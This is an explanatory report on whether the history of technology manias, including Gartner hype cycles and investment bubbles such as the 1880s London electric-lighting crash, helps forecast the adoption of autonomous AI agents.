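# Forecasting the Adoption of Autonomous AI Agents from the Record of Technology Manias

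## What is being forecast: agents, adoption, hype and bubbles

Autonomous AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with limited human direction. Most agents now on the market run on large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Investors have put a great deal of money into agents and the press has covered them heavily, which invites comparison with earlier rushes of enthusiasm for railways, bicycles, radio and the internet. Many people who bought shares during those rushes lost most of their money, although all four technologies stayed in use.

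The record of technology manias may or may not help predict how many people will use AI agents, and for how long. The terms "agent", "adoption", "hype" and "bubble" must be defined before using that record, because each has a loose and a strict meaning, and a writer can switch between the two without anyone noticing.

### What an agent does

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a project's failing tests (small programs that check whether the main one behaves as it should). *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, lists the steps that might follow. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The result of each step goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in the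 background on its own temporary machine and can then submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code.

A chatbot given the same complaint would reply with a suggested correction. The programmer would paste it in, run the tests, copy the new error message back into the chat and try again. The chatbot and the agent may use the same model, but the agent also has tools. Without tools, in Anthropic's words, the model "can only respond with text". A University of Maryland course distinguishes the two by their unit of work, which is a snippet of code for a chatbot and a whole feature or bug fix for an agent.

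AI agents have no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. It defines an agent broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) is broader still and counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is much stricter and requires memory that persists between sessions, planning over several steps, tool use, and freedom to act without a person approving each step. Botti's *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the word "agent" to research in the 1990s and describes a simple model under which even a thermostat qualifies.

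The definition of an agent matters for forecasting because a survey that lets respondents choose their own may count a company whose only "agent" is a help-desk chatbot. From here on, "agent" means an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps, with limited human direction. "Limited" is a matter of degree. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that a system's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, whatever tools it has, so the same coding agent may ask before every edit or work alone for an hour.

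### Attention, price, use, usefulness and safety

Discussions of hype tend to conflate five facts about a technology. Public attention is how much people write about it, search for it and argue over it. Asset prices are what investors will pay for a stake in the companies behind it. Use is what people do with it. Usefulness is whether their work is better, faster or cheaper than it would be without the technology. Safety is how often and how badly the technology does harm, and whether anyone can step in before it does.

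A hypothetical agent handles invoices for small building firms. In its first year, newspapers write about it every week, shares in its maker rise from $20 to $160, and 2% of building firms use it. It misreads one invoice in five, so it saves the book-keeper no time, but its mistakes do little harm because it cannot send money. By the sixth year, newspapers rarely write about it and the shares trade at $9, but 60% of building firms use it daily and it halves the time they spend on their books. It also now pays bills by itself, and every few months a typical firm finds that it has paid a forged one.

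Attention and the share price went from high to low, while the agent became more useful, more widely used and less safe. Anyone who judged the agent by the share price would have been wrong in both years.

The five affect one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from agents as a leading bottleneck to their adoption, which would make poor safety a cause of low use. But each needs its own measurement. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) measured use and output separately among tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where they work. They estimated that engineers who took up coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without them, but noted that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Test scores are a weaker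 guide to usefulness because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results on tests before release often overstate what a system can do in practice. The report also says that because agents act on their own, people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

### The rungs of adoption

Strictly defined, adoption is repeated use of a technology in real work or life, but published figures often measure something else.

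| Rung | Who counts | Usual evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | Anyone who recognises the technology | Opinion polls | Whether they have ever touched it |
| Tried it | Anyone who has used it once | Surveys, sign-ups | People who gave up the same day |
| Pays for it | Anyone with a payment in the period | Card and invoice records | Free use; subscriptions nobody opens |
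| Uses it regularly | Anyone who returns to it in real work | Activity logs, carefully worded surveys | Whether the work is any better |
| Lets it act without approving each step | Anyone who hands over a run of actions | Permission settings, logs | Checks that people make afterwards |

The ladder is a loose one, since many people use free tools every day without ever paying. People who are more likely to reach one rung are also not always more likely to reach the next. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent that programmers run by typing commands, and which of them were active on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who had used GitHub's Copilot heavily inside their code editors had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than engineers who had never used it there. But among those who tried it, engineers with any such experience had 12%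 to 15% lower odds of staying. The researchers suggest this is probably because they had a familiar alternative to go back to. A forecaster who expected the engineers most likely to try the tool to also be the most likely to keep using it would have been wrong about this group. However, two weeks is a short test of continued use, and the study covers about four months at a company that sells the product.

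*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that critics within the field objected to this confusion two decades ago, saying that adoption research stops at first use.

The top rung, unsupervised use, matters most for safety, but changes in it are hard to interpret. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. At the time, the product asked for approval of each action by default. 9to5Mac's *PSA* reported that from 14 August 2026 most paying users would start in a mode where an automatic classifier checks actions and blocks the dangerous ones. A jump in unsupervised use after that date may reflect only the change in the default.

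A forecast has to specify a level of adoption, a population and a date. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three measures of business use of AI that range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. All three could be right, because they cover different companies and count different things. "Agents will be everywhere by 2031" is too vague to score, but a forecaster could instead write "In December 2031, at least half of US firms with 20 or more employees will use an agent for real work every week."

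### Mania, bubble, hype cycle and diffusion curve

A mania, as the term is used here, is a period in which enthusiasm for a technology and commitment to it run well ahead of evidence that it is useful or safe. Later evidence may still vindicate the technology. The word has long been associated with madness, largely because of the Scottish journalist Charles Mackay, whose 1841 book on popular delusions covered financial frenzies alongside witches and alchemy, but the definition used here does not require anyone to be mad.

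An investment bubble involves a rise and fall in prices. A share in the Radio Corporation of America, then the leading radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Scholars disagree over whether such a rise and fall is enough to make a bubble. *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of William Quinn and John Turner's history of financial bubbles, uses the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's definition, under which it is enough that an "upward price movement over an extended range" then "implodes". Many economists add that the price must have departed from fundamental value, meaning the worth of the profits the asset can reasonably be expected to earn. Goldfarb and Kirsch want evidence that investors were fooled, since a sensible bet can also end badly. Eugene Fama, a founder of modern empirical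 finance, thinks the word has no clear meaning.

This report defines a bubble as a rise and fall that takes prices far from the value of expected profits. Nobody can be certain of a bubble until prices fall, so a forecaster in the middle of a boom has only the rise to go on. A forecaster who calls something a bubble is predicting that late buyers will lose money, not what will become of the technology. Radio, for example, survived the crash in radio shares. By contrast, Goldfarb and Kirsch report that when Bell's telephone company sought money in 1879, its shares sold for only $50, half their face value.

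Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, divides the course of expectations about a new technology into five stages in its *Hype Cycle*. A breakthrough attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists (the trigger). Success stories spread, along with scores of failures (the peak). Interest fades as trials disappoint and suppliers fail (the trough). Better products appear and companies learn what the technology is good for (the recovery), and then mainstream use takes off (the plateau). The curve in effect predicts that disappointment will come and, for technologies that survive it, will pass. Technologies often take three to five years to complete the cycle, "but some fall off along the way", according to the abstract of Gartner's hype cycle for AI agents, *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026). The abstract does not give the number that fall off, which is what a forecaster would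 most like to know. Without that number, the curve is equally consistent with agents recovering and with agents disappearing.

A diffusion curve plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology over time, rather than expectations of it. It is often S-shaped. Few people adopt at first, then each new user gives others a reason to follow, and growth speeds up until most of those who will ever adopt have done so. Something like the middle of this process appeared at Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers had more than three times the odds of trying the coding agent when over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. They could not separate imitation from the tendency of similar people to work together. A forecaster can fit a diffusion curve to past figures to predict how many people will use the technology and when. The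 least reliable part of the prediction is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, because a technology that will eventually reach 20% of its potential users can look almost the same in its early years as one that will reach 80%.

A durable platform is a technology that stays in wide use after the excitement ends and that people use to build other products and practices. The railways and the internet both became durable platforms, and *The Bubble Triangle* lists both among the transformative technologies that came with bubbles.

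### When a warning sign is worth something

The question is whether knowing that agents show the signs of a mania changes the probability that people will use them widely in five years.

To judge whether wild enthusiasm helps predict a technology's survival, we need to know how often it greeted technologies that lasted as well as those that disappeared. Doctors have a standard tool for this kind of comparison, the likelihood ratio. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines it for a positive test as the probability of that result in someone who has the disease, divided by its probability in someone who does not. For technologies, it is the share of survivors that drew wild enthusiasm divided by the share of failures that did.

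In a hypothetical group of 100 technologies, 40 lasted and 60 faded, so one picked at random has a 40% chance of being a survivor. In their early years, 30 of the 40 survivors and 45 of the 60 failures appeared on magazine covers. That is 75% of each group, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Of the 75 technologies that appeared on covers, 30 lasted, which is again 40%. Knowing that a technology appeared on a cover therefore does not change the estimate of whether it lasted, even though a list of 45 much-publicised failures would look alarming.

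A sign is informative when the two shares differ. For example, if 10 survivors (25%) and 45 failures (75%) lost most of their new users within a month, the likelihood ratio is one-third. Applying it means converting the starting probability to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the medical form of this rule. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or two-thirds. Multiplying by one-third gives odds of two-ninths, a probability of about 18%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 10 of the 55 technologies with that sign lasted.

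The ratio for signs of a mania could also plausibly be above 1. *The Bubble Triangle* notes that bubbles may provide technological projects with more capital than a more efficient market would have. If 90% of survivors and 45% of failures had passed through a mania, the ratio would be 2, and observing a mania would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 57%.

Estimating the real ratio requires a sample that wasn't selected for dramatic cases. Goldfarb and Kirsch faced a similar problem in studying what causes bubbles, so they assembled 58 technologies to compare those that had bubbles with those that did not. Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence more than once, because excited headlines, soaring shares and a rush of inexperienced investors tend to arrive together. If each sign had a likelihood ratio of one-third and a forecaster multiplied all three, a 40% chance would fall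 to about 2%. But if the three always appear together, they provide no more evidence than one alone, and the chance should fall only to 18%.

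## How often technologies follow the hype cycle

Gartner has drawn its hype cycle charts since 1995. People who have traced what became of the technologies on them found that most did not go from peak to trough to recovery. One count suggests that more than half of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

### From a sketch to an annual chart

Howard Fosdick, who wrote about corporate computing, published an early version of the hype cycle in 1992. According to David Gerard, a system administrator and cryptocurrency critic who has written about the curve's origins, Fosdick's graph showed publicity for an innovation peaking well before the innovation became useful to corporate computing departments. Fosdick wanted to help his readers pick technologies that would last. He suggested looking for early users who had found that a product worked, and he did not assume that every product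 would have them. He admitted that he had not quantified any of this.

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, adapted Fosdick's graph for a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. She later called the cycle "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). Gartner left out Fosdick's separate line for how effective the technology was and kept a single curve. Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003), the firm's guide to the method, labels the vertical axis "visibility". Gartner now says the axis measures expectations, but neither version has units.

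Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by consensus, based on how much hype it attracts and how mature it is. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mainly on hype in the early stages, because they know little else, and later give more weight to performance and adoption. The height of the curve therefore changes meaning about halfway along, from how much people talk about a technology at the peak to how much they use it at the plateau, so anything on the far right of the chart has already succeeded to some degree.

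The 2003 guide gives rough adoption figures for the stages. Adoption is almost zero at the peak, often well under 5% of the potential market when the recovery begins, and about 30% when the plateau begins.

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies follow the cycle, arguing that people stay the same even though technologies differ. They also described several kinds of technology that follow a different pattern.

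| Gartner's term | What happens | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Spreads without much fanfare, skipping the peak and the trough | Instant messaging, text messages |
| Phoenix | Swings repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment | Intelligent agents, biometrics |
| Ghost | Works, but too few people want it, so it lingers in the trough | Video on demand, interactive TV |
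| Extinct | Becomes obsolete before the plateau, usually because of a rival | Analogue high-definition TV |
| Embedded | Disappears as a category when other products absorb it | Push technology |

The "intelligent agents" in the table long predate today's language models, so enthusiasm for software agents had already come and gone by 2003. The bigger problem is that these categories and the main curve together cover almost anything that could happen to a technology. The guide gives no figures for how many technologies fall into each one, and without a count we can't tell whether the main curve is common.

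### What became of the technologies on the charts

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, found no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts in 2016, so he wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) compares two decades of the annual chart for emerging technologies with what happened afterwards. Technologies on the 1995 chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became commonplace. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost ready but took decades to mature.

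Gerard quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". According to a summary of his findings on a networking blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), many technologies died, others progressed unnoticed, and the charts missed some major ones even as they were becoming mainstream. Icon Ventures says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". Mullany thinks the curve has a good reputation because people are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest. His study is one investor's reading of the charts, but it starts from lists that Gartner drew up before anyone knew the outcomes.

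The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work by using Gartner's placements to trace technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again. The article lists cloud computing, solar power and social media as technologies that spread without a bust.

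The article gives readers little information for checking these estimates. The Economist supplemented Gartner's data with its "own number-crunching", but did not say how many technologies it followed, over which years, or how much use it counted as widespread. Another team using the same charts could get a noticeably different answer. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the newspaper that it is hard to say much definitively from such "vibe-based" data. The six-in-ten figure is the most useful one available, but it is only about as reliable as a careful guess.

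For their 2016 review, *The hype cycle model*, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for evidence of hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. All three studies depend on Gartner's records, and nobody outside the firm can reproduce its analysts' consensus.

### Gaps in the record

Some technologies drop off the charts, and others first appear partway along the curve. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the recovery slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. Generative AI first appeared on the emerging technologies chart in 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner dropped it from the 2022 chart, as BigDATAwire later noted, in the same year that ChatGPT made it famous. Someone tracing technologies from chart to chart that autumn might well have marked generative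 AI as a failure.

These gaps bias a count in both directions. Counting a technology as dead when it has only changed its name or merged with another overstates failure. Linden and Fenn say, for example, that machine learning and statistical regression became data mining in the 1990s. Stopping the count too soon also overstates failure, since a technology may succeed later. Video on demand was a "ghost" in 2003 and is now an ordinary way to watch television. But the count overstates success when a technology such as the smartphone joins the chart only after it has begun to do well, because similar technologies that failed early never joined it.

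The curve on Gartner's chart always rises after the trough, and a technology that fails disappears from the chart. Gartner does label technologies that it expects to fail or be overtaken "obsolete before plateau", and an analyst in its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some enter the trough and never come out. Gerard complains that promoters of cryptocurrencies have used the curve to present a slump as evidence of coming success. He replies that a technology in the trough has yet to show that it has any substance.

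### A guide to timing for buyers

Most of Gartner's customers are companies deciding when to buy a technology, and they can find the chart helpful without believing that every technology recovers. Gartner suggests that clients move early, move cautiously or wait, depending on their appetite for risk. Linden and Fenn advised even adventurous companies to buy before the trough only when a technology was strategically important to them. They also warned companies against dismissing a technology because it had disappointed people.

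The advice about the peak is sound, especially if many technologies fail, because a company that waits never pays for the ones that die. The advice about the trough depends much more on the chance of recovery. Suppose a $100,000 pilot of a technology in the trough will save a company $200,000 if the technology recovers and nothing if it does not. A manager who assumes it will recover expects to gain $100,000. If the chance of recovery is 40%, however, the expected saving is only $80,000 and the pilot loses $20,000 on average. A larger saving would justify the pilot, but the manager can't work out how large it must be without knowing the chance of recovery, which the chart does not show.

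The charts have also been poor at predicting timing, as speech recognition shows. In the 2003 guide, Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for a fast technology, five to eight for a normal one and one or two decades for a slow one, and conceded that the fastest were hard to spot in advance. A buyer who cannot tell which speed applies knows only that the technology may take anywhere from two to twenty years. Linden and Fenn recommended setting priorities with other methods, which rate technologies against each other, and described the hype cycle as a "useful educational tool". That seems about right, because it can stop a manager from buying something just because everyone else is, although managers could learn that without a curve.

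### Agents at the peak

Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of its chart for artificial intelligence in August 2025. In September it added them to its chart for emerging technologies in general, just short of the peak and two to five years from the plateau, according to BigDATAwire. If the plateau still means adoption by about 30% of the target audience, this is a testable forecast that agents will reach that level between late 2027 and late 2030.

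Gartner published its first hype cycle devoted to agentic AI on 2 April 2026. It covers more than 30 technologies and practices, according to *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle*, a blog post by the software company Tray.ai. In *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, Gartner puts agentic AI as a whole at the peak but spreads the individual entries along the curve, and warns against treating them as a single technology. The chart would therefore be compatible with coding agents flourishing while another kind of agent disappears.

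Generative AI is the nearest precedent, and it has not obviously followed the curve. Gartner judged that it was sliding towards the trough by August 2024. In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) looked for signs of that slide in public data on venture capital, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary of the study by Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, reports that generative AI was gaining momentum when the hype cycle predicted decline. Media attention fluctuated, but investment kept growing. Website traffic dipped in 2023, which the researchers suspected was due to university holidays, and then recovered.

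The study is good evidence that the public and investors had not lost interest, but weaker evidence that generative AI had escaped the trough, which Gartner describes as the stage when early adopters report poor performance and low returns. A company can be unhappy with its chatbot while venture capitalists invest heavily in the chatbot's maker. Rising investment would also be expected at a peak. Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory and suggest that products offered free to individuals may skip some of the stages. *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (University of St Andrews, 2026) describes a separate study of 200,000 posts on X, which also found that reactions to ChatGPT departed from the usual pattern, but that study covered only the first five months after the launch.

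Some people expect agents to skip the trough too. The blogger dselz (2026), in *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic*, accepts that agents are at the peak but argues that employees are already installing them for ordinary work, where market researchers don't see it. Linden and Fenn's guide did list a rapid move from consumers to companies as one sign of a fast-track technology. But its signs of a slow one included scarce skills, major changes to business processes and a "science-fiction-style fascination" that runs ahead of what the technology can do. Agents arguably show signs of both. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027.

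Gartner's placement of agents on the hype cycle does not give a probability of lasting use, because Gartner does not publish a recovery rate with it. The Economist's estimates allow a rough calculation. If agents fall into the trough and then do as well as the technologies in The Economist's sample, they have a 40% chance of recovering. If 20% of technologies at the peak avoid the trough, and all of those last, the chance of lasting use rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4), or 52%. The estimate that a fifth of technologies complete the cycle is not a survival rate, because it leaves out those that came into wide use without a bust.

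Whether a 40% recovery rate is a good or bad sign depends on how many technologies come into wide use overall. Suppose that 20 out of 100 technologies complete the cycle, and that these are the 40% that emerge from the trough. Then 50 entered the trough and 50 did not. The Economist does not report how many of the 50 that never entered came into wide use. If 20 did, the overall rate is 40%, the same as in the trough, so knowing that a technology had entered it would not change a forecast. If 35 did, the overall rate is 55%, and entering the trough is a bad sign. If 10 did, the overall rate is 30%, and entering the trough is a mildly good sign, perhaps because a technology must attract interest before it can fall into the trough.

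Agents may also differ from most of the technologies in that sample. According to the 2003 guide, a technology at the peak should have almost no adoption, yet 17% of organisations in Gartner's own survey had already deployed agents. Either the survey includes some very limited deployments or agents are further along than their position on the hype cycle implies. A 40% to 50% chance that agents will reach roughly 30% of their potential users is a reasonable starting estimate, but it rests on so little evidence that good data on who keeps using them should easily outweigh it.

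## What comparative studies of investment bubbles show about survival

Researchers can study investment bubbles more systematically than hype cycles because stock exchanges record share prices. They know a fair amount about when a new technology is likely to have a bubble, but much less about whether people keep using the technology afterwards. One crash, in London in the 1880s, suggests that a bubble can delay adoption by years.

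### Looking for bubbles that never formed

Most books about bubbles describe famous ones. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of racehorses that won the Triple Crown. If the winners ate more oats than vegetables, the losers may have done the same. To find out what causes bubbles, Goldfarb and Kirsch also needed to study technologies that could have had one but did not.

They studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, drawing on research into long economic cycles. For each one, they read histories and newspapers of the time to learn how people expected to make money from it, and checked whether share prices had boomed and crashed.

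The telephone is a hard case to classify. Investors paid only half of face value for Bell's shares in 1879, but within months the last of them sold for $600 each because Western Union, the leading telegraph company, had agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Goldfarb and Kirsch used old Boston newspapers to reconstruct the share price of a successor company. It rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to about $150 by the summer of 1884. This boom and bust may not have been a bubble, because investors had sensible reasons to buy when a strong rival withdrew, and perhaps to sell while lawsuits over Bell's patent dragged on. Few novices could have bought shares at the start, since even the smaller shareholders of 1879 held stock with an average face value of more than $1,100, about three times a worker's annual pay.

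### Four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four things that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit from a technology and how. In the early 1920s, department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, while the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programmes to sell radio sets. Nobody knew whether the profits would come from programmes, sets or transmitters, so optimists about any of them had something to invest in. Investors in the telephone faced less uncertainty once the US Supreme Court upheld Bell's broad patent, because they then knew which company would benefit.

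Investors also need a pure play, a company whose success depends almost entirely on the technology. Large companies with many other products developed some important innovations, so investors could not bet on those innovations alone.

A shared story then helps bring buyers together. Human flight makes a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public.

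Finally, novice investors are more likely to believe the story, and more of them enter the market when trading becomes easier or prices have been rising for years. Goldfarb and Kirsch tracked access to the market partly by calculating how many months of an average worker's wages it took to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange. During the dot-com boom, customers of the online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to trade with borrowed money as customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker.

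Goldfarb and Kirsch use the four factors to score each technology from 0 to 8, where a higher score means a bubble is more likely. After settling the method, they tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. These are a better test than the cases they used to develop the theory. The score is still sometimes wrong, and Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss technologies that should have had bubbles according to their theory but did not.

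The method is also somewhat circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble if many novices were arriving and identifiable stories were circulating at the time. Those are two of the four factors they use to predict bubbles, so the score is bound to predict "bubbles" better than it would predict which share prices will soar and collapse. Predicting share prices is harder and matters more to an investor.

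### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate their theory with arc lighting. On 29 April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps, and newspapers covered it widely. Wealthy local businessmen who knew Brush or his associates funded his company. Most intended to keep their shares, which rarely changed hands. Perhaps forty dubious promoters also tried to raise money for electric lighting in Cleveland, but there is little evidence that they raised much. The city had an exciting technology, a pure play and much uncertainty, but novices had almost no way to invest, and no bubble formed.

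Speculating was much easier in London than in New York. The London stock exchange settled accounts every two weeks, so traders could buy shares they could not yet pay for and hope to sell them at a profit before payment was due. It also listed small companies, whereas the New York exchange restricted the number of securities it traded and required settlement the next day.

Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, trace the money raised by electrical ventures in the 1880s. Anglo-American Brush, a London company, bought the rights to Brush's system outside North America in 1880 and sold licences to other companies. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public, about half of it by Anglo-American Brush and its licensees. Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

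In August 1882 the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid out the cash they had received from licensees as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. They assured shareholders that the company still had ample reserves, but these turned out to be shares in the licensees, recorded at face value rather than market price. In December the directors demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Many investors had paid only part of the price of their shares and were legally bound to pay the rest on demand. The share price collapsed, and by early 1884 a share on which an investor had paid £8 was worth £1.

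The crash hurt competent companies too. Robert Hammond, one of the licensees and arguably the best electrical engineer in Britain, had helped start small public electricity supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton. After 1882 he could not repeat this. Banks were reluctant to lend to electrical companies, and customers would not pay until the equipment had met demanding warranties. Meanwhile, failed licensees were selling off their generators and lamps cheaply. Hammond could not find new investors and closed his company in 1885.

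Goldfarb and Kirsch also blame what they call the Electric Light Act of 1885, which they attribute to the bubble and to lobbying by gas companies. But the Electric Lighting Act is chapter 56 of the statutes of 1882, and the dating error weakens their explanation. A repeal schedule in the Irish Statute Book lists later electric lighting acts from 1888, 1899 and 1909, but none from 1885. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the House of Commons accepted the final changes to the bill on 14 August 1882. Shares in Anglo-American Brush had already fallen over a few days in May, but the demand for more money that caused their final collapse was still four months away.

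If anything, the excitement of 1882 made the law more generous to private electricity companies. The Act let a local authority buy out a company after a fixed term, paying only the second-hand value of its equipment. The Commons had set the term at 15 years. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible, told MPs that he now expected some installations to cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and persuaded them to allow up to 21 years.

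Even a 21-year term put investors off. In March 1888 a speaker in the House of Lords called the Act's purchase and licensing rules "fatal", according to Hansard. New supply companies had begun selling shares in 1887 because they expected Parliament to extend the term to 42 years, and Kennedy and Delargy report that many had been waiting for the change.

The crash and the Act probably did different kinds of damage. In *Shorting the Future?* (2020), Kennedy and Delargy found that regulation and competition from gas had no perceptible effect on the industry's stock-market launch in 1882, and blamed short-sighted, self-serving managers at the industry's most prominent company. Their later paper finds that the Act discouraged would-be electricity suppliers, while the crash deprived electrical equipment makers of money. When large-scale supply began in 1888, Britain had few good equipment makers,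 and electrification was slow and expensive.

Electric light eventually spread across Britain, but investors in Anglo-American Brush gained little from predicting this correctly. Arc lamps were too bright and noisy for ordinary rooms, and the company's incandescent bulbs were worse than those of Edison and his British rival Joseph Swan.

### Bubbles and lasting use

Brush's lamps were the same in Cleveland and London, so something other than the technology must have caused the difference in share prices. Stock-exchange rules are a plausible explanation, although comparing two cities cannot rule out others. Such rules have little to do with a technology's usefulness or a user's reasons for choosing it.

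Several of the innovations that Goldfarb and Kirsch studied show the same separation between share prices and use.

| Technology | Share prices | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | RCA's shares fell 97% between 1929 and 1932 | Lasting |
| Aviation | Shares fell about 96% after 1929 | Lasting |
| Telephone | Milder boom and bust in the 1880s | Lasting |
| Insulin | No speculation found | Lasting |
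| Laser | No boom and bust | Lasting |
| Polyester | No boom and bust | Lasting |

All six technologies in the table lasted, with or without a bubble, so the table cannot show whether a bubble makes lasting use more or less likely. The table includes no failures partly because Goldfarb and Kirsch started from innovations that researchers considered important, and such a list contains few outright failures. A forecaster can't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how often failed technologies had bubbles.

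The extra capital that bubbles provide is one reason to expect a ratio above 1. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, points out that inventors receive only a small part of the benefits of their inventions, so investors normally put too little money into innovation. A mania may make up some of the shortfall, even though the last people to invest do badly. *The Bubble Triangle* adds that bubbles may encourage more people to start companies, and that those companies can later apply what they develop in other industries. But the money has to reach people who will build something useful with it, and in London in 1882 much of it went back to shareholders as a dividend.

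### Crashes without foolish investors

Some economists study booms and busts without assuming that anyone was foolish. According to Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that a sharp rise in share prices across an industry makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily mean that average returns will be low. The risk of a crash is greater when prices are also volatile and companies are issuing many new shares.

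The two findings are compatible because the industries that do not crash may keep rising. Suppose that, after a steep rise, half of industries lose 40% and the other half gain 60%. An investor who buys all of them gains 10% on average, even though each has a 50% chance of crashing. An investor who avoids them all escapes the crashes but also misses the gains.

Pástor and Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe how prices could boom and collapse even if investors acted sensibly. In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few companies use it, investors can limit their risk by also owning other shares. Good news about the technology raises those companies' share prices, but it also makes adoption across the whole economy more likely. Investors can't diversify away a risk that affects everything they own, so they demand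 a higher return, which lowers share prices.

For example, investors might expect a share to pay $5 a year indefinitely and require a 5% return, making it worth 5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. After the technology spreads through the economy, they might expect $6 a year but require 10%, making the share worth 6 ÷ 0.10, or $60. The price has fallen by 40% even though the technology has succeeded and the company is more profitable.

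In Pástor and Veronesi's model, such a boom and bust is visible afterwards but nobody could have predicted it, so the model gives forecasters no way to time a crash. The effect is greatest for technologies that are very uncertain and spread quickly. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that theories of this kind do not explain why booms and busts should be more likely when many novices are investing. Both explanations could be partly right, since a price might rise for good reasons and then rise further because inexperienced people joined in. The model also complicates forecasts of use, since it implies that a crash in AI shares could result from agents becoming common.

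### AI shares and spending

In October 2025 Goldfarb told *WIRED* that AI scored 8 on the 0-to-8 scale. Investors should take that seriously, but it is one expert's judgement of a boom still under way. The score is based on uncertainty, pure plays, stories and novices, not on how well agents do their work, so it is not evidence that people will stop using AI agents.

Wang and Chen argue that we should look for bubbles in each layer of the AI industry, from chips and data centres to models, applications and agents, rather than ask whether AI as a whole is in one. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. As of May 2026, they saw the clearest signs in highly valued private model developers, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They were less worried about the leading chip suppliers, which have large revenues.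 They propose statistical tests for each layer but do not carry them out, so their conclusion is an informed interpretation of other people's evidence.

Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual capital spending on AI would be about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion by 2031. The chip designer Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. Nvidia's revenue shows that demand for chips is real, but it is also spending that its customers will have to earn back.

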